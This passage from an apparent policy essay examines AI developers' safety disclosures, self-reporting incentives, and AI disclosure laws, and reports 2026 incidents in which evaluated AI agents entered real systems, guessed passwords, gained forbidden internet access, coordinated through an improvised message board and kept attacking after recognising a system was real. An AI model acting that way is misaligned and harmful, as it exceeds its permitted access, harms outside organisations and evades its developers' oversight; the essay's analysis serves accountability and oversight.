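Bowen and colleagues reviewed the disclosures of six developers and found that few reported test results from both before and after safety mitigations. OpenAI compared the two for o1 in some detail. Google reported only post-mitigation tests of dangerous abilities for Gemini 1.5, and said refusals had become more frequent but gave no rate. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models, but did not define how low or report how the released version performed. Meta published one sentence about its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and did not make clear which version of Llama 3.1 it had tested.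 DeepSeek and Alibaba reported no details of either kind of test. Outside evaluators mostly tested the released versions, possibly because they had access to nothing else.

To show how the two results could guide a decision, the researchers tested four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough for the released models to answer. They then used GPT-4o to turn the questions into open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied.

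| Model | Correct on multiple-choice questions | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

If the highest acceptable score on the chemistry questions is 60%, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release, while o1 might be safe on OpenAI's own servers. If the limit is 80%, all four models pass. The sample is small (10–15% of 39 requests is about four to six answers), and the researchers present the exercise as an illustration rather than a verdict on the models. Newer models have replaced all four, but the reasoning does not depend on the choice of models.

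A developer has a much stronger case for leaving out refusal rates than for leaving out capability results. If a model has no dangerous abilities, it hardly matters whether it refuses. Bowen and colleagues answer that refusal rates on a harmless model show whether the safeguards will be ready for the next one, which is a reason to report them but not an urgent one. But a company that relies on refusals is counting on nobody getting past them, and without the capability results, readers cannot judge how much harm could follow if someone does.

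A refusal rate can mislead even as a description of the safeguards. Larkfield's model answered 2 of 100 dangerous requests, but the refusal rate doesn't show whether those answers were vague or complete instructions. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, therefore reports both how often the model does not comply and how severe its answers are when it does. Suppose one model complies with 10% of requests at an average severity of 0.8, and another with 80% at a severity of 0.1. Multiplying compliance by severity gives 0.08 for both. The first model has rare but serious failures, while the second refuses only 20% of requests, so the product alone would hide which problem the developer has to fix.

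### Conclusions without thresholds

Readers cannot test Larkfield's last statement, that the risk is acceptable, because they do not know whether the company would have reached a different conclusion if 18 volunteers, or all 20, had succeeded.

The AI Lab Watch post found this gap in the reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI considered its models close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 was approaching the maximum score, and on the others OpenAI's models matched or substantially beat human experts. OpenAI did not explain why it thought o3 could not yet give novices that help. In cybersecurity, it ruled out dangerous ability because its models did not succeed sufficiently at professional-level hacking puzzles. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of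 them, and OpenAI did not say what percentage would be sufficient.

Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests beside those of earlier Gemini models, which made the new model look like a modest improvement. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores. Gemini beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. For one test, the human scores came from a harder version, so the comparison slightly favors the model.

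None of this proves that the models were dangerous. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that AI systems quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk, and that one well-known test often reads like a science quiz. A model can therefore beat experts on such a test and still be little help in a laboratory. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have reasoned this way and been right, but their readers could not tell, because the companies published strong scores and a reassuring conclusion with no argument connecting them.

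Studies of larger collections find similar gaps. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* graded 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a public evaluation project. The evidence supported 38.1% of all the claims well, but only 26.3% of the safety claims. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. About three quarters had some safety-specific content in their documentation, but this was often a general warning that the model may produce harmful content, with no account of how it was tested or when its safety training failed. Most frontier developers keep their strongest models off Hugging Face, so these figures describe model cards in general better than they describe OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

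Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the claims about frontier models with the gravest consequences tend to come with the least evidence. Researchers who report an ordinary benchmark score often release the questions, but a developer that reports that outside testers found that its model gave no dangerous help with weapons almost never publishes the procedure or the reason for its threshold. They also cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which found that no major developer adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell how much of a high score comes from memorization.

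### The STREAM reporting standard

A checklist makes omissions of this kind easier to spot. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew one up for chemical and biological benchmarks after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- the threat that the test is about
- how the test was built and graded
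- elicitation
- the model's results
- a comparison, usually with humans
- the interpretation

Several of the criteria address the faults in Larkfield's card. The developer has to name the exact version it tested, which would reveal the February checkpoint. It also has to state which safeguards were active, describe its elicitation, and explain which scores would count for or against a dangerous ability and whether it chose those scores before or after running the test. In a model answer from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of human novices, would be strong evidence against expert-level ability. A higher score would be only minor evidence for it and would call for more testing. All of this must appear in one document, so a developer cannot meet a criterion by citing someone else's paper.

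Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM standard to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of these researchers had helped write STREAM's criteria with McCaslin's larger team, and one had led that team. Of the 23 criteria they compared, 16 were met in part or in full by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full, and naming a result that would prove the conclusion wrong. Individual tests met fewer criteria, with OpenAI's best-documented test at least partly meeting 11 of the 20 that applied, Anthropic's 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's 5 of 19.

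The companies wrote the reports before STREAM existed, so the scores do not show that they ignored it. Reed and colleagues also chose these three reports because they were among the most detailed available. They recorded their reasons for each grade and sent the grades to the companies for comment. Most of the criteria appeared in at least one of the reports, which suggests that the criteria are practical, and developers could improve a good deal by copying one another.

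Larkfield could score well on STREAM even if its model were unsafe or its tests were poor. McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can meet the standard while describing a badly flawed evaluation, as long as outsiders have enough information to see the flaws. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for evaluation results, warns that developers may present complete documentation as proof of rigorous testing. STREAM's first version also covers only benchmarks, so most of it would not apply to Larkfield's trial with 40 volunteers.

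### Models in use inside the company

Every standard so far applies to a report that already exists, and developers usually write one when they release a model. Suppose Larkfield's engineers have used the February checkpoint since 10 February to write training code and prepare data for the next model. A system card that accurately describes the risk to customers from 15 March onward leaves out the nearly five weeks when the model had its closest access to Larkfield's own systems. If Larkfield never releases the model, there may be no card at all.

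In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that if a model used internally is misaligned (pursuing goals its developer did not intend) or under an attacker's control, it could plant weaknesses in code, distort safety research or corrupt the data that trains its successor. Their concern covers any model that does such privileged work, even if the public can use it too. Harm to outsiders can also begin before a release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in one of OpenAI's own evaluations.

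The researchers propose disclosures in four categories.

| Category | Examples of what the developer would disclose | Main worry about disclosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, scores on tests of AI research, share of internal computing they use | Rivals learn the company's strategy and may speed up |
| Usage | Kinds of task, how long models work without human direction, share of changes to training systems that an expert reviews | Rivals learn working methods, and critics learn how little supervision there is |
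| Safeguards | Monitoring, attempts to defeat the monitoring, results of tests for misalignment | Attackers, or the models themselves, learn how to evade it |
| Governance | Prohibited uses, who has access, response to worrying behaviour, how often the rules change | Embarrassment if the rules are weak |

Charnock and colleagues choose four questions for developers to answer first, because the full list would be demanding. Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and what will it do if it sees them? How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models? What safeguards apply inside the company? What share of the changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

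Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. A separate periodic report is more work than adding a chapter to the system card, but it covers uses unrelated to a particular release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California's SB 53 already requires frontier developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The law does not specify which facts about internal use the summary should contain, and Charnock and colleagues offer their list partly to fill that gap.

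Some of this information is already public. Anthropic disclosed that employees used its Mythos model widely in the later stages of development, and that the company set aside 24 hours for alignment tests before wide internal use. This is evidence that companies can make such disclosures, though they are likely to volunteer the facts that reflect well on them.

Claims about a model used only internally are harder to verify than claims about a public one, because outsiders cannot try the model themselves. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written report could later be held against them. That seems optimistic, because outsiders are least likely to learn the truth about internal use. They also recognise that pressure to publish could discourage a company from examining its own practices too closely, which is a form of strategic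 ignorance. They propose letting outsiders review the most embarrassing matters in confidence. That protects the company's reputation, but a company that fears its regulator still has a reason to avoid examining its practices.

### Security risks and workload

Developers object that reporting in this much detail could help attackers and that it takes up the time of safety teams already working to a launch date.

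The security objection is much weaker for the facts that the misleading reports above left out than for test questions or the design of internal monitoring. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that Larkfield allowed one attempt per task, used an old checkpoint, or would have changed its conclusion if ten volunteers had succeeded.

Bowen and colleagues propose that when details are dangerous to publish, government AI safety institutes receive the full methods and results in confidence and write public summaries. Under STREAM, a developer can leave out a sensitive detail without losing credit if it gives the detail to an independent party and publishes that party's statement about it. Involving an outside party is better than letting the company decide alone, because readers cannot tell whether a detail was cut for security or to avoid embarrassment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier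 AI* says that redactions should not conceal findings merely because they are unfavourable, and only someone who has read the full text can check whether they do.

Vishwarupe and colleagues add a rule for information that is too sensitive even for confidential review. Their proposal for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has three tiers. Authors publish their evidence if it is safe to do so. If it is not, they show it to a confidential panel and publish a summary with reasons for the redactions. If they can do neither, they may still mention the claim but may not use it to conclude that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release. Under this rule, if Larkfield kept its biology test entirely secret, it could not state that the risk is acceptable. A conference can enforce the rule by rejecting the paper, but nobody has the same power over a system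 card unless a law provides it.

The objection about workload is weaker for tests that a company has already run well. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their criteria and found that a few sentences were often enough, since the evaluators already know details such as how many questions they asked and which model they used. Regular reports on internal use would take more work, partly because running difficult research benchmarks every quarter requires a lot of computing. Charnock and colleagues did not study how much staff time the reports would take, though they expect most of it to go into setting up the first one. They favour tying each report's length to how much the risk has changed. If it has changed little in a quarter, the report need do little more than confirm the previous assessment, but the developer would normally decide whether that was the case.

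## Penalties and leniency for companies that report on themselves

In January a misconfigured test account let Larkfield's customers use a model without safeguards for six hours. Suppose this broke a safety rule and the regulator doesn't know. Larkfield can report itself and accept a penalty, or stay silent and risk a larger one. Its choice depends on the size of the two penalties and the chance that the regulator finds out anyway.

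### When reporting costs less than silence

Let F be the penalty for a company that stays silent and gets caught, p the chance of getting caught, and s the penalty for a company that reports itself. Silence costs pF on average, and reporting costs s for certain. A risk-neutral company, meaning one that cares only about the average cost, therefore reports its violation if:

s ≤ pF

If F is $1 million and p is 0.2, Larkfield reports as long as doing so costs no more than $200,000. A company that dislikes risk would report even if s were slightly higher.

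A regulator could satisfy this condition by forgiving everyone who confesses, but that would weaken the rule. Suppose Larkfield could save $150,000 by never checking its test accounts. An expected penalty of $200,000 is enough to make it check. But if confessing removes the penalty, Larkfield does better to skip the checks, report whatever goes wrong and keep the $150,000.

In 1994, Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed setting s, the penalty for a company that reports itself, just below pF, the probability of being caught multiplied by the fine. A company deciding whether to break the rule then faces almost the same expected penalty as before, so the rule deters it almost as much. A company that has already broken the rule does slightly better by reporting.

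The regulator also saves money, because it doesn't have to investigate companies that have confessed. Suppose it oversees 1,000 companies, 100 of which have broken the rule, and it inspects one in five at a cost of $50,000 each. Without self-reporting, it spends $10 million on 200 inspections, catches 20 violators and fines them $1 million each, collecting $20 million. If it lowers the penalty to $199,000 for companies that confess, all 100 violators come forward and pay a total of $19.9 million. It then inspects one in five of the other 900, which costs $9 million. Deterrence and income hardly change, but the regulator saves $1 million and learns about 100 violations instead of 20.

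Those 180 inspections find nothing because every violator has confessed. The regulator will therefore be tempted to cancel them. If companies expect it to cancel the inspections, p falls to zero and no company has a reason to report.

Outside inspection raises p, the chance that a lapse is discovered. Suppose an embedded evaluator who can read Larkfield's logs has a 50% chance of noticing the January lapse, independently of the 20% chance that somebody else does. The chance that both miss it is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, so the chance of discovery rises to 0.6 and the expected penalty for staying silent to $600,000. The regulator can then fine companies that confess up to three times as much as before without giving them a reason to stay silent, which makes the rule up to three times as strong a deterrent.

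A company's own search can have a similar effect. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* points out that finding a problem through a self-audit may make the regulator more likely to hear of it, for instance from a disgruntled employee. If the chance of discovery was 0.05 before Larkfield's engineers wrote a memo about the lapse and 0.2 afterwards, the expected penalty for staying silent quadruples. This gives Larkfield a stronger reason to report the lapse, but it also discourages the company from searching for problems.

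The discount also needs a time limit. Once an investigator or a journalist is asking about the lapse, p is close to 1, and Larkfield would confess for almost any reduction. A regulator that still offers the full discount at that point is reducing the penalty in exchange for information it was about to get, and encourages other companies to wait before reporting.

### A $1 million fine and a $1.2 billion fine

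California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation gives an expected penalty of $200,000 when p is 0.2. For a company with worldwide turnover of $40 billion, a fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.2 billion, and the expected penalty at the same p would be $240 million.

Reporting can also delay the release of a company's next model. If the delay costs the company D, and staying silent would avoid it, the condition for reporting becomes s + D ≤ pF. Even if the regulator forgives the whole penalty (s = 0), the company reports only if the delay costs it no more than pF.

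The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that delaying a new model puts 5% of such revenue at risk, or about $5.5 million a day. The smaller expected fine of $200,000 would then equal the cost of less than an hour of delay, and the larger one would equal the cost of about six weeks. The real cost of delay could be much lower, because revenue is not profit and customers who have to wait may still buy later. If it were a tenth as high, the smaller expected fine would still equal the cost of only about nine hours of delay.

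Finding incidents can also cost more than a small fine. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI is spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for cases in which its agents misbehaved. Half a day of this search costs more than $200,000, so a company that cared only about an expected fine of that size would not pay for it. OpenAI must have other reasons for the search, which could include protecting its reputation, reducing the risk of lawsuits, avoiding harsher regulation and fixing the problem.

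### Reputation, other agencies, lawsuits and managers

The basic condition includes only one regulator's penalties. Suppose Larkfield's customers would cancel $30 million of contracts if it reported the January lapse, and $100 million if they discovered that it had hidden the lapse. With a $1 million fine and p at 0.2, silence costs $20.2 million on average, which is less than the $30 million lost by reporting, so Larkfield keeps quiet even if the regulator charges nothing for a confession. Customers would have to punish the cover-up about five times as severely as the lapse for reputation to favour reporting, or about twice as severely if p were 0.5.

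A regulator can waive its own penalties but not those of other authorities. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published in Information Age, describes an early briefing for the responsible minister that called the incident low in impact and without regulatory implications. The government has since been considering whether the breach broke Australian law. A company that reports to a lenient regulator still has to consider what prosecutors, privacy authorities and foreign governments might do with the same facts.

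Private lawsuits make the problem worse. Suppose the people affected by the January lapse could win $50 million if they learned of it. If Larkfield's report reaches them, or a court can order Larkfield to hand it over, reporting makes a $50 million loss nearly certain. If Larkfield stays silent, it has a one-in-five chance of that loss, or an expected loss of $10 million. Reporting therefore adds about $40 million to its expected loss, far more than any discount on a $1 million fine could save. Lawmakers could remove this obstacle with a privilege like the one some American states created for environmental audits.

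The calculation also assumes that the company acts as a single person. Suppose Larkfield's chief executive will receive a $5 million bonus if the model is out by the end of March, and expects to leave before any regulator uncovers the lapse. Reporting would cost the chief executive the bonus, while the shareholders would pay for the consequences of silence. Raising the company's fine from $1 million to $1.2 billion may make no difference to this decision unless the board also takes back bonuses or the law holds managers personally responsible. Some leniency schemes instead protect the employees involved whenever the company confesses. This makes managers more willing to report, but gives them less to fear from breaking the rule.

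### The EPA's Audit Policy

As Stafford explains in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, the Environmental Protection Agency's 1995 Audit Policy reduces or cancels civil penalties for violations that a facility finds through a documented self-audit, discloses, and corrects within 60 days. A company that meets all the conditions can avoid all of the fine that is based on the seriousness of the violation, and one that found the problem without a systematic audit can still avoid 75% of that portion. The agency can still collect whatever the company gained by breaking the rule. If Larkfield had saved $150,000 by skipping its checks, a regulator using this design would take back the $150,000 even if it waived the punishment, so confessing would not make the violation profitable.

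*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) uses a comprehensive data set on use of the policy to examine how enforcement affects companies' decisions to report themselves. Companies were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. This fits the condition s ≤ pF well, since enforcement raises a company's estimate of p and immunity lowers s. It also means that a leniency programme does not replace inspectors. However, an earlier analysis found no evidence that inspections and enforcement actions made companies use the policy more.

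*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) examines whether companies that report their own violations also police themselves effectively. It found that regulators eased their scrutiny of self-reporting companies, and that these companies went on to comply better. Lighter scrutiny is a further reward for reporting, but it is risky if companies confess to small violations to hide large ones. The study cannot fully separate the programme's effect from differences between the companies that join and those that don't, because careful companies may be both more willing to report and more likely to improve.

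Short found that companies that commit to policing themselves comply better only under certain conditions, the Stanford Social Innovation Review noted. She and Toffel studied industrial facilities covered by the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

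*Big Field, Small Potatoes* compared violations that companies disclosed under the Audit Policy with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and more often concerned missing paperwork than pollution. A company with a serious violation has more to fear from lawsuits and bad publicity, which the agency cannot prevent, so a reduced penalty may not persuade it to report. A regulator that offered AI developers similar terms could receive many reports about late forms but none about a result like Larkfield's 14 volunteers.

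The Audit Policy also relied on conditions that AI regulation mostly lacks. Environmental law contains thousands of specific requirements, so a company usually knows when it has broken one, and inspectors can visit a factory and sample its waste. After reporters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki, the company said the field had no clear standard for reporting misalignment that shows up in training, testing or use, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The argument was convenient for a company that had just failed to disclose an incident, but the standard is indeed missing, and a leniency scheme can offer a company little for reporting an event that breaks no rule.

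### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same high ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the following year. It soon asked the space agency NASA to receive the reports, because pilots were unlikely to confide in the body that could suspend their licences. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic describes a mistake or hazard, and NASA removes the identifying details before adding the account to a public database. The FAA may not use these reports to punish the people who file them, unless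 the reports concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it waives the penalty for anyone who reported the violation to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, and the person must meet a few other conditions, such as having no recent violations.

In the model's terms, s is close to zero. This barely weakens deterrence, because the protection covers only honest mistakes and careless pilots risk dying in a crash. NASA has received roughly two million reports, which shows that people will report near misses when it is safe to do so, but not how many incidents go unreported. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but better aircraft, instruments and training also contributed, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the reports.

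A separate FAA programme for airlines is a closer model for AI developers. The FAA forgoes a civil penalty if an airline reports an unintentional violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation at once and puts a lasting remedy in place. Airlines have good reason to accept these terms because FAA inspectors examine their records and the FAA can revoke their permission to fly. Few AI regulators have comparable access to records or can stop a developer from operating.

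Anonymity would also be hard to copy. Removing a pilot's name from a report protects the pilot because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but there are so few frontier developers that a report of an agent breaking into a company during a particular kind of test could identify the developer even without its name. A neutral body could still collect such reports and tell other developers what to check, but the reporting company would need a legal promise of leniency instead of anonymity.

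### The Medicare, Gemini and Claude incidents

In several incidents in 2026, a model under evaluation got into real systems that its developer had not meant it to touch. The incidents show how long developers took to learn what their models had done and then to tell others. The Medicare dates are in Australian time.

| Event | Developer learned of it | Those affected learned of it | Public learned of it | What prompted discovery and publication |
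|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare statistics portal, 19 June | By 12 August | 10–11 September | Late September | A search of old records after the Hugging Face incident, then an announcement by Australia's prime minister |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems, May | Late July | Date not given | 18 September | A notice from the outside tester, then questions from The Wall Street Journal |
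| Claude models breach three organisations, from April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July | A search of old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure, then Anthropic's own announcement |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems, January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Preparation of records for an outside investigation, then Anthropic's own announcement |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI was late both to discover the breach and to disclose it. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach; the documents show only that it had done so by 12 August. It then took at least 29 more days to contact Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids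 full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had learnt that it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

The government caused some of the delay after that. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and Information Age reports that staff found the email almost 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Meanwhile, the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The recipient of a confidential report may therefore also want to keep the matter quiet, at least until it has repaired its systems.

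Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. If so, Services Australia was unlikely to detect it, and under the basic condition OpenAI had little reason to write. But the breach could also have come out through OpenAI's staff, who knew about it, and reporters were already talking to some of them. According to Fortune, Reuters revealed the wiki incident a few days before OpenAI emailed Australia. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The timing does not show that the Reuters story prompted the email, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

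Google's delay was mainly in telling the public. Its model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's software and retrieve a piece of information. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the fictional company shared its name with a real one, and that the testing firm, Irregular, had left internet access open by mistake. The model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Irregular told Google in late July, and Google confirmed the incidents about seven weeks later.

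The Tribune's *Google's Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that Google had informed the companies and federal authorities, but went public only after The Wall Street Journal asked about the incidents. Google considered public disclosure unnecessary because the model had done no damage and had stopped once it recognised its mistake. This is a reasonable argument that the incidents were not severe, but a weaker reason not to publish them, because other developers could have learned from the open connection and the public had only Google's word that the model "acted appropriately".

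Anthropic was slow to discover its incidents but disclosed the first three quickly. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began searching on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and identified all three cases the next day. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had noticed the intrusion.

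These incidents were more serious than the Gemini incidents as Google described them. In the worst case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data, and continued its attack after recognising that the system was real. Anthropic disclosed its incidents within a week, while Google kept its apparently milder ones from the public for seven weeks. The fine for each company cannot explain this difference, and the same testing firm knew about both sets of incidents. Anthropic may have valued a reputation for candour more, or it may have wanted to disclose the incidents before somebody else did. Google may have thought the matter too small to announce.

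Because Irregular had tested models for several developers, one developer's disclosure made discovery more likely for the others. Competition authorities use a similar effect against cartels by offering the best terms to the first member to confess. An AI regulator could reserve its largest penalty reduction for the first developer to report a fault in a shared testing system, which would give each developer a reason to report before its rivals do.

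Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident Months After It Happened* (2026) reports that Anthropic first searched the transcripts with an AI agent, partly for speed, and that the agent missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found the January incident, which its first search had missed, in August while assembling material for METR, the outside organization it had asked to investigate. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* says METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information with it.

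### Different remedies for late discovery and late disclosure

Leniency can shorten the time between discovery and disclosure, because a company that knows about a problem can choose whether to report it, but it cannot directly speed up discovery. In the Medicare case, full compliance with a rule requiring a report within a day of discovery would have cut the delay by at least four weeks and left up to eight. Removing the rest would have required monitoring that detected the breach in June.

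KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports Kwon's testimony that OpenAI has since started monitoring models in real time during training, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet. He said this allowed the company to alert the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours. This is the company's own account of a single case, but the difference from June is large. A regulator could encourage such systems by offering the full discount only to companies that had adequate monitoring in place before the incident.

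It would also have to decide when a company counts as having discovered a problem. In its report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI acknowledged that one of its teams had noticed in late May that agents were using an improvised message board and gaining forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the incident in July did not recognize the significance of this. If the reporting deadline starts when any employee sees a warning sign, companies will send regulators many false alarms. If it starts only when senior managers understand what happened, a company can delay it by keeping them uninformed.

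## Legal duties to disclose and how they have been enforced

California and the European Union already require frontier developers by law to disclose safety information, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under all three laws, the deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the developer learns of it, so none does much about late discovery. The laws differ more in what a company must publish, what it must send to officials and the penalties for false statements.

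### What each law requires

According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, California's SB 53 was the first American law to regulate frontier developers. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in early 2026 aligned most of it with SB 53, though it has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

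The EU AI Act covers more models, because it presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, poses "systemic risk". The Act states its duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 fills in the details. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code. Signing it is voluntary, but those that don't sign have to show compliance some other way.

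The table gives the Californian and European rules as originally adopted, and New York's as amended.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer publishes | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same as in California | A summary of training data; under the Code, summaries of its framework and model reports where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk |
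| What it sends to officials | Critical incidents, and regular summaries of risk from internal use, to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical incidents and registration details, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Serious incidents and, under the Code, the full framework and model reports, to the Commission's AI Office |
| Usual deadline for an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm (5 for a serious cybersecurity breach) |
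| Maximum penalty for a false statement | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a false answer to an official request |
| Who enforces the law | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

OpenAI knew by 12 August 2026 that one of its agents had entered the Medicare portal, and it told Australia on 10 or 11 September. A 15-day limit would have required a report by 27 August, and a 72-hour limit by 15 August. But the breach would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident in California. SB 53 uses that term for four kinds of event:

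- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

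Only the last of these can cover an event that does little damage. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the Hugging Face attack also fell outside California's disclosure rules. In August OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It proposed defining these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face but might not cover the agents that took over a German-language wiki, since a public wiki holds little confidential information.

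The European rules may have a similar gap. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, although signatories to the Code are expected to assess risks throughout a model's life. Probably none of the three laws would require Larkfield to report its lapse in January, which harmed nobody.

### Holding a developer to its own framework

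SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The law lists the subjects the framework must address, such as the thresholds at which an ability becomes dangerous, the safeguards for models that reach them, and the risks of internal use. The developer decides what to promise on each subject. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

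Suppose Larkfield's framework promises at least two weeks of testing for biological risks on the final version of each model, but Larkfield spent only three days testing a February checkpoint. California's attorney general could seek a penalty using only the framework and the test records, without having to show that the model was dangerous or that Larkfield had lied. If the framework had promised only "appropriate testing", what Larkfield did might have complied.

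Outsiders can help enforce this kind of duty, but only to a limited extent. They can see that Larkfield hasn't published a document it promised, but they would need access to its records to see that it cut a test short. A watchdog group that spots a breach also has to persuade the attorney general to act, because only he can sue for SB 53's penalties.

### Banning false and misleading statements

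SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

If Larkfield stated publicly that its model gives no meaningful help with dangerous biology, the statement would be false, because the company's own test on volunteers found that the model helped a great deal. A system card that gave only the 98% refusal rate would be harder to challenge, because its one sentence on biology would be true. The attorney general would have to argue that leaving out the volunteer test result made the card misleading, and Larkfield could answer that the card describes the product customers actually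 receive. Larkfield's good-faith defence would look weaker if the attorney general obtained the notes of the meeting where the head of safety asked for a month's delay.

A company cannot escape this ban by promising less in its framework, but it can reduce its legal risk by saying less. A vague statement such as "We take biological risk seriously" is almost impossible to prove false. SB 53 therefore also has to specify what a developer must say, and it requires the developer's report on each new model to summarise the risk assessments that the framework calls for. Enforcing the ban also depends on somebody finding out the truth. If nobody outside Larkfield learns of the volunteers, nobody can show that the letter was false.

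### Demanding documents and testing the model

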